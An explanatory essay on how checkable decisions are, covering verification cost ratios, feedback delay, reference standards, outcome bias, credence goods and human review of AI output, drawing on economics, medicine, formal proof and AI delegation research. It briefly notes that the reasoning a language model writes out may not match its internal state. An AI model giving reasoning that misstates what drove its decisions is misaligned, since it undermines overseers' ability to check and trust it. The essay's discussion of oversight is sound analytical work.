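# Measuring how checkable a decision is: verification cost, feedback delay and ground truth

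## What it means for a decision to be checkable

A decision is checkable to the extent that someone can find out whether it was a good one with an acceptable amount of expense, effort and delay. Economists have studied this problem for goods whose quality buyers cannot easily judge, medical statisticians for diagnostic tests, and psychologists for how people judge each other's choices. Checkability matters more as people hand decisions to AI systems, because someone who no longer makes a decision may not notice when it goes wrong.

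Decisions vary in how easily they can be checked. A software developer deciding whether to accept a patch (a small change to a program, written by someone else) can run the program's test suite, a set of automatic tests with known right answers, and often gets a result within minutes. An employer can check a hiring decision by watching the new employee's work for a year or so, but even then nobody sees how the rejected candidates would have done. A drug regulator may have to decide whether to approve a cancer drug because tumours shrank in an early trial. Patients care about whether people who take the drug live longer, and checking that may take years of follow-up. When a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court eventually learns whether the defendant came back and whether the police made a new arrest, but if the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether release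 would have been safe.

### Checks, ground truth and reference standards

A check is any procedure for judging whether a decision was good. Running a test suite, doing an audit, getting a second opinion and following up after ten years are all checks. Ground truth is the fact or standard that would settle whether the decision was right, even if no one can observe it. In practice, people usually work with a reference standard, which is a label, test or expert verdict that stands in for the ground truth.

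In medicine, researchers evaluate a new diagnostic test by comparing its results with a "gold standard" or, alternatively, a reference standard, and assuming that this comparator detects the patient's true state (Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues, 2025, *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*). Such a study directly measures the agreement between two tests. If the comparator is wrong about some patients, the new test's correct results for those patients will count as errors.

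STARD, a widely used set of reporting rules for studies of diagnostic accuracy, defines the reference standard as "the best available method" for establishing whether a condition is present. It allows the standard to be a laboratory test, a scan, a combination of methods or later follow-up of the patient. The best available method can still be poor. *A Systematic Review on the Diagnosis of Pediatric Bacterial Pneumonia* found little agreement on which tests should serve as the standard for pneumonia in children, and concluded that researchers had never truly validated the diagnostic tests in use.

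Each of the four decisions has such a stand-in. Tests stand in for whether a patch is correct, but a patch can pass every test and still contain a fault that no test covers. A supervisor's rating stands in for the new employee's real contribution, tumour shrinkage for longer life, and an arrest record for whether the released defendant committed a crime.

### Output, reasoning and outcome

People can check a decision at three points. They can look at the output, which is what the decider hands over, such as a patch, the name of the chosen candidate, an approval or a release order. They can look at the reasoning and ask whether the decider weighed the evidence properly, given what was known at the time. Or they can wait for the outcome, which is what happens afterwards.

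| Decision | Output check | Reasoning check | Outcome check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a patch | Does the patched program pass its tests? | Did the programmer find the cause of the fault, or only suppress the symptom? | Does the fault come back once people use the program? |
| Hire a candidate | Does the candidate hold the qualifications the post requires? | Did the panel ask every applicant the same questions and weigh the answers alike? | How well does the person work after a year or two? |
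| Approve a drug on early data | Do the approved uses match the patients in the trial? | Did the reviewers weigh side effects and patients who dropped out? | Do patients live longer? |
| Release a defendant | Does the order comply with the law? | Did the judge consider the charge, the record and the risk of flight? | Does the defendant return to court without a new arrest? |

The division has a precedent in health care. In 1966 the physician Avedis Donabedian proposed assessing the quality of care by its structure, process or outcome. *Whatever can go wrong, need not go wrong*, an article on quality in epidemiology, describes process as the activities that make up care, such as diagnosis and treatment, and outcomes as the changes in people's health attributable to it. Structure covers the conditions of care, such as equipment and staff. Licences and qualifications are checks on structure.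 A patient can learn something about a doctor from them, but cannot use them to distinguish the doctor's good decisions from the bad ones.

Work on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, makes a similar distinction. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) separates outcome-level monitoring, which examines the final result, from process-level monitoring, which tracks the intermediate steps, resources and methods. It describes process-level monitoring as more expensive but essential for tasks that are critical or run for a long time. The paper uses "outcome" broadly enough to include a pass or fail flag on a finished piece of code, which the table above treats as a check on output. The difference between output and outcome is small for a software patch but very large for a drug, because the approval document may be in order years before anyone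 knows whether the drug extends life.

Checking the reasoning behind a decision requires no waiting, but the written reasons may not be the ones that produced the decision. Tomašev and colleagues caution that the reasoning a language model writes out does not always match its internal state, and the minutes of a hiring panel may have a similar problem.

### One outcome is weak evidence about one decision

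A good decision can turn out badly, so outcomes are an imperfect check on decisions, even though they are what people care about in the end. Baron and Hershey (1988) built a set of experiments around this point in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead.

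Someone can check the reasoning for operating without knowing whether the patient survived. If survivors live 15 more years on average, and a death in surgery counts as zero, a patient can expect 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years with the operation, against 10 years in pain without it. A patient who especially dreads an early death might still refuse. But the decision to operate is clearly defensible, even though about eight in every hundred patients will die in surgery.

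Baron and Hershey gave 20 students two versions of the case, far apart in a list of fifteen. The operation succeeded in one, and the man died in the other. The students rated the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average, they rated the same decision 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Seven of the eight students asked afterwards said that outcomes should not count in such ratings, but those seven also showed the bias.

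The original study of the heart case had only twenty students. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it online with 692 participants, each of whom saw only one version. The effect was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Part of the increase probably comes from the design, since the original students saw both versions and could remember their first rating and repeat it. Participants who said that outcomes should not matter still showed an effect of 0.64, although this estimate is imprecise (0.21 to 1.08).

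Baron and Hershey still describe two legitimate uses of outcomes. First, when someone judging a decision does not know what the decider knew, a bad outcome suggests that the risk may have looked high beforehand. This is one reason governments hold inquiries into accidents and seldom into successes. Second, in a series of similar decisions, people can learn about the underlying probabilities from the outcomes, much as they can learn about a deck of unknown composition by drawing cards from it.

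The outcome of a single case can be weak evidence of how good a decision was. Suppose a careful physician operates on patients whose risk of death is 8%, and a careless one on patients whose risk is 16%. An observer who doesn't know which physician is operating starts with even odds. A death is twice as likely under the careless physician, so it moves the odds of carelessness to two to one. A survival, which is far more common under either physician, multiplies those odds by 0.84/0.92, or about 0.91, so it barely changes them. Over a hundred patients each, the expected deaths are 8 and 16, which makes the two physicians much easier to tell apart. Outcome checks therefore work best on classes of decisions, such as a hospital's operations or a court's releases over several years. For a single decision with a large element of chance, most of the evidence has to come from the output and the reasoning.

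### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists have studied a version of the same problem in how buyers judge quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when the buyer can learn their quality. Buyers can judge a search good by inspecting it before they pay, and an experience good only after they have bought and used it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality remains expensive to judge even after purchase. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good and wine as one of an experience good. Car repair is the standard example of a credence good.

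After a car repair, the customer can usually judge whether the service was sufficient but not whether it was necessary (Chiu and Karni, 2020, *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*). If the garage did too little, the customer can tell because the car still does not work. If it replaced the whole engine when the car needed only a small adjustment, the car runs just as well as it would have after the adjustment, and only the bill is different.

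Pretrial release has the same asymmetry. A court learns which released defendants fail to return, but not which jailed defendants would have returned. A decision-maker who is held accountable only for visible errors has a reason to make the invisible ones. There is some evidence that this happens in medicine. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Physicians' families may differ from other people in health and habits, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure unnecessary surgery, but we would expect it if patients who can check medical advice reject some of it.

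The comparison also suggests that checkability depends on who is checking and what arrangements are in place, as well as on the decision itself. A patient with medical training may be able to judge a treatment that another patient has to take on trust. Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin with the familiar advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. The old part proves that the mechanic replaced something, and a customer who knows what to look for can see whether it was defective. Software tests also make checking easier. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Jason Wei points out that reading code for errors is tedious, but anyone with good test cases can check a proposed solution quickly.

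On this scale, a patch with thorough tests is close to a search good, because the developer can inspect it before accepting it. A hire is mostly an experience good. A drug that extends life by a few months on average is a credence good for the individual patient, who cannot know how long they would have lived without it, even if a large trial can estimate the average effect across patients.

### Why rate decisions by checkability

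Delegation means handing a task to someone else together with the authority to carry it out. Tomašev and colleagues also include the transfer of responsibility and accountability in their definition, and they exclude trivial outsourcing, such as a program calling a subroutine. Whoever delegates a decision bears the consequences of the other party's errors and needs to know how many of those errors would be detected. For example, an assistant might make 50 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions on each of two tasks. If checks catch 90% of the mistakes in one task and 10% in the other, 5 mistakes go undetected in the first and 45 in the second, even though the assistant's error rate is the same for both.

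Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind list verifiability among eleven characteristics of a task that a delegator should consider, along with others such as criticality, reversibility and subjectivity. They define it as the relative difficulty and cost of validating the result. Mathematical proofs are highly verifiable, so a delegator can accept them from a source it does not trust, whereas open-ended research is hard to verify and requires either a highly trusted delegatee or expensive supervision. They also say delegators should split tasks until each piece is checkable. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that AI learns most easily the tasks that are easiest to verify. If that is right, an AI delegatee is also likely to be more capable at tasks that are easy to check.

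It seems right to keep verifiability separate from criticality, reversibility and subjectivity. Criticality is how bad a failure would be, reversibility is whether anyone can undo the effects, and subjectivity is whether success is a matter of preference or of fact. A decision can be easy to check and still be irreversible or subjective. An operator can confirm in seconds that a command has deleted a database, but may have no way to get it back. A client can say at once whether they like a logo, although the standard is entirely a matter of taste. A single score that combined all four properties would make it hard to identify the decisions that most need care, where a failure would be serious and nobody would notice it in time.

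The list's definition of verifiability, however, covers the difficulty and cost of validation without setting a scale for measuring them. The list defines "duration" as the time a task takes to carry out, so a drug approval that a committee decides in an afternoon would count as short, even if the survival data arrive five years later.

A fuller account of checkability requires measuring several things separately. These include the resources needed to check a decision compared with those needed to make it, how long outcomes take to appear, how well early indicators predict them, and how often the reference standard is wrong. Others are what anyone can learn about the options not taken, how many decisions it takes to tell skill from luck, whether criteria written in advance can settle whether a decision was correct, how easily the decider can game the check, and whether informed people agree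 on what counts as correct.

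## The cost of checking compared with the cost of deciding

The verification ratio is the cost of checking a decision divided by the cost of making it oneself. Both costs include labour, money and computing time. The ratio is meaningful only if the reliability of the check is stated, because a quick glance takes little effort but catches few errors. At a ratio of 0.1, someone who delegates a decision and checks the result spends a tenth of what making the decision would have cost, while at a ratio of 1, checking every result saves nothing.

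Wei's examples cover most of the range. A sudoku takes a long time to solve because the solver has to try many candidates, but anyone can check a finished grid by going through the rows, columns and boxes. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives a more extreme example, in which someone multiplies two 1000-digit primes and asks for the primes back. Finding them is practically impossible, but checking them takes a split second. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, since the natural check is to repeat the sum. Checking only the last ten digits is faster but misses any error further left. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing that people "eat only bison and broccoli" takes seconds, but testing whether the diet is good for them takes years, most of which is spent waiting for its effects.

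The four recurring decisions vary similarly in how much work checking takes compared with deciding. With a good test suite, checking a patch takes much less work than writing it. Having a second hiring panel interview the same candidates takes about as much work as the first panel did. Checking an early drug approval may require a new trial with survival data, which costs far more than the committee's deliberations did. A lawyer can review a judge's order in less time than the hearing takes, but nobody can find out whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court, no matter how much they spend.

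A low ratio isn't enough to make delegation worthwhile. Suppose the check has ratio r and rejects a share q of the results, and the delegator redoes each rejected one. The average effort per result is then r + q times the effort of doing the work oneself, so delegation saves effort only if r + q is below 1. With a ratio of 0.3 and half the results rejected, the total is 0.8, a saving of one fifth. This calculation leaves out the time spent explaining the task and the damage from errors the check misses.

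### What NP does not show

People often cite NP, a class of problems in computer science, to support the claim that checking is easier than doing. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. For example, the problem of whether a sudoku grid, of any size, has a solution is in NP because a completed grid is such a certificate. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly without a certificate. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP are different, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but not quick to find.

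NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the belief that P ≠ NP therefore implies only that checking is easier than finding among problems that are easy to check, which is a much weaker claim. Wentworth's counterexample is a program that eventually halts. Writing one is trivial, but no procedure can always determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

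Commenters on the post objected that a delegator doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. If the delegator can't tell whether a program halts, they can send it back and ask for one with a proof that it does. Another commenter offered what seems to be a cleaner example. Multiplying two primes produces a number with exactly two prime factors, but checking such a number without being told the primes generally requires factoring it. If the producer also hands over the primes, the check becomes easy.

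How much effort it takes to check a decision, compared with making it, depends on what the decider gives the checker as well as on the problem. Some optimization methods produce a certificate that their solution is the best possible, so a phone can verify what a large computer found. Showing that a problem has no solution is usually harder, because the checker has to know that the search was thorough, although certificates sometimes exist for this too.

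Another reply to Wentworth suggests that checking should never take much more work than doing, because anyone who can solve a problem can check an answer by solving it again and comparing. This limit holds for a sum, which has one right answer. The ratio can be well above one for an essay, because writing a second essay on the same subject does not show whether the facts in the first are right.

### Verifier's law

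Along with the verifier's law, which ties how easily AI learns a task to how easy the task is to verify, Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Five properties make a task verifiable in this sense:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalability: many checks can run at the same time.
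- Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions, rather than only pass or fail them.

Only speed and scalability are about cost, but all five properties matter for training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many solutions and shifts towards the kinds that score well, so it learns more when it can get many scores quickly and those scores are accurate and fine-grained. As evidence, Wei observes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. However, Wei also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check tasks to compare with. Factoring shows why the fifth property, fine-grained scoring, matters. A proposed pair of factors can be checked instantly and perfectly, but a wrong pair gives no hint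 of how close it was, so a system learns little from a failed attempt.

The law is about ease of training, and an easily trained task isn't necessarily safe to delegate. Training can work even when the check is sometimes wrong, because it averages over a very large number of attempts, but someone delegating a single drug approval needs to know whether that approval is correct.

A check used during training may also be unavailable once the system is in use. *Rethinking Verifiability* discusses competition mathematics, where a program can score practice answers against an answer key. Without the key, checking an answer is almost as hard as solving the problem, because the answer alone does not show the steps that led to it. An AI system trained with the key could become very good at new problems while its users still have no easy way to catch its mistakes.

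### When a worker has reason to check

Even a cheap check is only useful if someone carries it out. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses how often to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result. The worker delegates with probability d and checks with effort s, which runs from 0 to 1. The detection function φ(s) gives the share of AI errors that this effort catches. After catching an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. If the worker succeeds with probability w and the AI with probability a, the chance of success is

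p(d,s) = (1 − d)w + da + d(1 − a)φ(s)w.

The first term covers tasks that the worker does alone and gets right, and the second covers those the AI gets right. The third covers tasks where the AI makes an error, the worker catches it, and the worker then does the task correctly.

More checking effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns. How fast detection rises depends on α, the worker's reliability as a checker. In the paper's default example, the detection rate at effort s is φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), checking costs s, the AI costs nothing to run, w is 0.75 and a is 0.65. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. Doing the task by hand costs 5(1 − β), where β is the worker's efficiency, or 2.5 when β = 0.5.

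The verification surplus is what the worker gains from checking, minus the effort s spent on it. Redoing a failed task has a 75% chance of turning a loss of 6 into a gain of 8, which is worth 0.75 × 14 = 10.5. Redoing it costs 2.5, so each caught error is worth 8. The AI gets 35% of tasks wrong, and the worker catches an error with probability φ(s), so the surplus is 0.35 × 8 × φ(s) − s, or 2.8φ(s) − s.

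The first small amount of effort catches errors at a rate of 2α, so checking is worthwhile only if 2.8 × 2α is greater than 1, which requires α above about 0.18. A worker at this threshold could catch about 26% of the AI's errors by checking with full effort, but checking still wouldn't be worthwhile. Above the threshold, the best effort s satisfies 1 + 2αs = √(5.6α). For α = 1, s is about 0.68, which catches about 58% of errors and raises the chance of success to about 0.80. The verification ratio is then 0.68/2.5, or 0.27.

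The employer has more at stake. In the default example, it gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure and bears 30% of the worker's costs.

| Choice (β = 0.5) | Chance of success | Worker's cost | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task by hand | 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegate without checking | 0.65 | 0 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegate and check (α = 1) | 0.80 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 8.5 |

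A worker who is poor at checking is personally best off delegating blindly, although this makes the work worse and loses the employer 1.85 per task. This can happen even when the worker is neither lazy nor overconfident, because effort burdens the worker more than the employer and failure hurts the worker less.

Some changes in behaviour are abrupt. The worker's payoff is linear in d, so the best choice is almost always to delegate everything or nothing. For a worker with very low α, doing the task by hand is the better choice only when efficiency β is above 0.72. If β falls slightly below that, the worker switches from doing every task to delegating every task unchecked, and the chance of success drops from 0.75 to 0.65.

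A similar jump happens when a worker gets better at checking. At β = 0.8, a worker with α below about 0.35 does everything by hand. Just above that, the worker delegates everything, and checking effort jumps from 0 to about 0.75. Success falls slightly, from 0.75 to 0.74, because delegating and checking now saves effort but doesn't yet match the success of manual work. At β = 0.5, the worker already delegates, and checking effort increases smoothly from zero as α passes 0.18.

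Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the thresholds visible, so 0.18 and 0.72 are not estimates for any real job. The qualitative pattern holds in most of the variations they try, although an extra penalty for heavy delegation makes the switch more gradual. Making the AI more accurate can also lower the quality of the work, because it can lead workers who are efficient but check badly to stop doing the work themselves.

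### How long people spend reviewing AI output

The best available figures come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports from the benchmark's timings that an expert needs an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, which gives a verification ratio of 0.27.

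Review time limits how much even a perfect model can help. Lijo divides the time an expert needs unaided by the time the expert spends specifying the task, waiting and reviewing, and gets a maximum speedup of 3.6 times for OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5. GDPval's own estimate, which includes the time experts spend redoing failed work, is between 1.12 and 1.39 times. The r + q rule predicts about the same. With a ratio of 0.27 and half the outputs rejected, the total time is 0.77 of the unaided time, which is a speedup of 1.3 times. OpenAI's announcement of GDPval described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts.

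Expert review is also far from perfect. When Patwardhan and colleagues had experts compare finished pieces of work, each comparison took over an hour, and two experts agreed only 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time and was faster and cheaper. Someone who would accept 71% agreement from experts might well accept 66% from the grader in order to spend much less time and money on checking relative to deciding.

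A less encouraging example from radiology illustrates how a check can take a lot of time and catch few errors. Huang and colleagues use one clinician's diagnoses of 38 cases to show how their model connects to data. They estimate that checking the AI took the clinician 62% as long as diagnosing a case alone and caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. The clinician fully matched the expert labels in 17 cases working alone and in 15 with the AI. The AI alone matched them in 14, so the 9% estimate rests on a single case.

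Reviewers can save time by skipping some outputs if they have a way to choose which. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI tools for regulated firms, finds that reviewers must check all the output of a tool that gives no confidence signal. When the tool cited sources and stated its confidence, reviewers could skip about half of its output, and errors stayed within the set tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool also verify its own work reduced the share needing review only from 49% to 44%, took 2.3 times as long, and pushed errors above the tolerance.

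How long a reviewer should spend checking depends on how often the tool errs and how much harm a missed error does. Lijo gives an example in which finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it is as bad as losing 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile if more than 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%, of drafts contain an error. The best checking time is about 12 minutes per draft at an error rate of 10%, and less than a minute at 1%. These calculations require knowing the error rate, and to be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, a reviewer would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

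A wrong belief about the error rate can lead a reviewer to miss errors. In a small experiment, Lijo had an AI reviewer check briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. When told that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. When told the true rate, it let none through. The experiment didn't test human reviewers, but people probably also check less when they expect fewer errors.

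### Answer keys, test suites and proof checkers

People can lower the verification ratio by preparing in advance. Test suites do this for code, and answer keys, as Wei notes, do it for competition problems. Preparation pays off when many decisions share it. Suppose a test suite takes ten hours to write and a minute to run, and each patch takes two hours to write. For a single patch, checking costs 601 minutes against 120, a ratio of 5. Spread over a hundred patches it costs 7 minutes each, and the ratio is about 0.06. (This assumes that the tests are right, and test suites have faults too.)

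*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that the author of a scientific paper structures the argument once, while each reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct the reasoning. A little extra work by the author to make the argument easier to check can save a lot of work in total.

Formal proof is the most extreme case of preparation. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or AI systems write mathematics in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff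 directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

The work turned up 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, along with many minor ones such as typographical errors. The most substantial concerned a key result, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, notes that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Human readers had had decades to find the error. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, proves the theorem by another route.

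Checking a proof by machine can take substantial computing power. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Machine checking still took far fewer resources than having specialists read the proof would.

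Lean cannot confirm that a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all zero, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. Nobody could prove it, so people would discover this mistake. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because Lean will accept its proof.

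Such mismatches occur in practice. OpenAI released a large collection of AI-generated mathematics in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of those does not include a statement of the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper's headline claim is a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the headline claim.

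The definitions behind the formal statement of the classification take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof passes. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would pass. But an overly loose definition might go unnoticed. Even so, a person who wants to be sure of the theorem has to read only the definitions, instead of 15,000 pages of argument.

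In other fields, writing the statement can be the hard part. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, also by Wentworth, considers a contractor who delivers a large piece of code. A formal tool could in principle prove that the code does what the client wants, but stating what the client wants precisely enough for the tool might take as much work as writing the code. Nobody knows how to write such a statement for a hiring decision.

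A verdict that takes little work to reach can leave more work for later. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) discusses a thought experiment by the mathematician Terence Tao, in which an AI-designed cancer treatment has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a large trial, but no human understands how the AI found it. Hullman worries about what happens if the treatment later fails and nobody can explain what the original claim rested on. The verification ratio includes the work of reaching a verdict but not the work of finding out what went wrong afterwards.

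### Is checking usually easier than doing?

The broader dispute is about ordinary work, where no answer key or formal proof is available. According to Wentworth, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano believes that checking solutions is generally easy and that people can therefore delegate most work, including AI safety research. Wentworth thinks this is badly wrong. Wentworth argues that if you thoroughly researched a random object in your house, you would usually find flaws that made your life worse and that you would have paid to avoid. The manufacturer had no reason to fix them because you never noticed them.

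One commenter replied that researching popular products more often reveals clever features than hidden flaws. Buyers also have limited time, and a product can be well worth buying even if a very long investigation would find improvements. This seems right for shopping, but it is less reassuring for decisions where an unnoticed flaw could be catastrophic.

Wentworth's other examples are harder to answer. In one, a hundred workers each make one part of a product that works only if every part does. The product fails at launch, and each worker may be unable to tell, even in hindsight, whether their own part was to blame. In another, a shopper wants the fridge that best serves their long-term values, but would not recognize a valid proof that a given fridge did so, because they don't understand their own values well enough to check the proof's assumptions.

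*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that judging whether a statistical analysis suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the analysis. A researcher who delegates the analysis to an AI agent therefore still does nearly as much thinking as before, but does it while checking the agent's work.

The case for easy checking relies mostly on everyday experience. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it. Critics in the discussion of *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* answered that this holds only because nobody expects reviewers or investigators to catch everything. The reply was that delegation doesn't require catching everything either, because a meaningful chance of getting caught is enough.

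AI can also help with checking. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike observes that people are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large codebase but much better at judging whether a bug is real once a model has pointed it out. A specific complaint is therefore easy to check, though one participant in the earlier discussion noted that this doesn't make it easy to check a claim that no bugs remain.

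Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how reliable the check has to be. If a piece of work has ten faults and a reviewer has an even chance of spotting each one, independently of the others, the reviewer will find at least one fault 99.9% of the time and all ten about 0.1% of the time. This review is excellent for rejecting careless work or deterring fraud, but close to useless if a single remaining fault could let an attacker into a hospital's computers.

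## How long outcomes take to appear

Feedback delay is the time between a decision and the appearance of the outcome that shows whether it was right. Nobody can check an outcome before it happens, however much effort they spend. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) contrasts a compiler error, which a programmer sees within milliseconds, with a venture capital investment, which may take years to succeed or fail. Loan defaults often appear months after the lender's decision. Among the recurring examples, the delay is minutes for a failed software test, weeks or months for a missed court date, and years for a cancer drug's effect on survival.

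Machine learning researchers call this delay verification latency. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) defines it as the time between the arrival of a case and the arrival of its correct label. The latency is infinite if the label never arrives, as when a defendant is jailed and no one can observe whether they would have come back to court.

One decision can have several delays, because a patch's tests may miss a fault that surfaces much later. In ten open-source projects, Cabral, Minku and colleagues, in *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, found that defects took between one day and 11.5 years to be discovered. The median was typically close to 90 days or lower, according to *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023). Delays are longer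 in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, traced 125,183 kernel bugs and found an average delay of 2.1 years and a maximum of 20.7. Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* puts the median at only 0.7 years. These figures cover only bugs found so far. A bug from 2024 could enter the data only if someone found it within about two years, so the true delays are probably longer.

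Evidence that a patch is bad also tends to appear before evidence that it is good, because a single fault can prove a patch bad, while no fault-free period is long enough to prove it good. In *Towards Reliable Online Just-in-time Software Defect Prediction*, Cabral and Minku label a patch clean if nobody finds a defect within a set waiting time, and they correct the label if a defect turns up later. Cabral and colleagues suggest waiting 90 days as a compromise between labels that are often wrong and labels that are out of date.

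Early results are misleading when failures appear before successes can be confirmed. Suppose 20 of 100 patches are defective, and half of the defects surface within a month. After a month, the only labels available are ten "defective" ones, so the failure rate among labelled patches is 100%, while the true rate is 20%. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) makes the general point that if the delay is unrelated to both the outcome and the decision, the available labels give an estimate that is merely out of date, but otherwise they can give a biased one.

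### Why delay is harmful

One harm of delayed feedback is that errors continue until the results arrive. If a company adopts a bad hiring test and sees the first results after a year, it will have used the test on a year's worth of candidates. The number of decisions made before the first result is the rate of decisions multiplied by the delay, so a committee that makes 20 decisions a year with a five-year delay makes 100 decisions before it learns how the first one turned out.

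Longer delays also allow fewer rounds of learning. A programmer whose tests take five minutes can revise an idea dozens of times a day, while a drug developer who waits five years for survival data gets about eight rounds in a forty-year career. Running many trials at once helps, but not when the design of one trial depends on the results of another. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) applies the same reasoning to self-improving AI systems, arguing that they can progress no faster than the slowest physical test needed to validate each improvement.

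Conditions may also change before the outcome is known. Cabral and Minku study tools that predict which software changes will cause defects, and cite earlier work by McIntosh and Kamei in which such tools lost a large proportion of their predictive performance after a year. If there is a 90-day wait before a change is labelled "clean", even the newest of these labels describe the project as it was three months ago. Cabral and Minku find that changing conditions and late labels together make the tools unstable, so a tool that performs well on average can still fail badly for a while.

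### When delay costs a fixed amount

Mathematical theory describes how much a learner loses by having to wait for outcomes. It measures this loss as regret, the difference between what the learner earned and what the best single option would have earned over the same decisions. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) compares two settings. In a stochastic problem, each option has fixed odds, such as a treatment with a constant 60% chance of curing each patient. In an adversarial problem, the outcomes can follow any sequence, including one that an opponent picks to mislead the learner.

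In the stochastic setting, delay adds a fixed loss. Suppose the committee above is choosing between two treatments whose success rates differ by 10 percentage points. With at most 100 outcomes pending, the delay causes at most 100 × 0.1 = 10 extra failures on average, whether the committee makes 1,000 decisions or 10,000. The loss doesn't keep growing because the success rates stay the same, so old outcomes remain good evidence.

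In the adversarial setting, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of a learning method. Each copy makes one decision and then waits for the result, while the other copies take their turns. If the method's regret after n decisions without delay is at most f(n), and every outcome arrives τ decisions late, the regret is at most

(τ + 1) × f(n/(τ + 1)).

For many methods f(n) grows like √n, so the delay multiplies regret by √(τ + 1), which is about ten when 100 outcomes are pending. Over 10,000 decisions, ignoring constants, regret rises from 100 to about 1,000.

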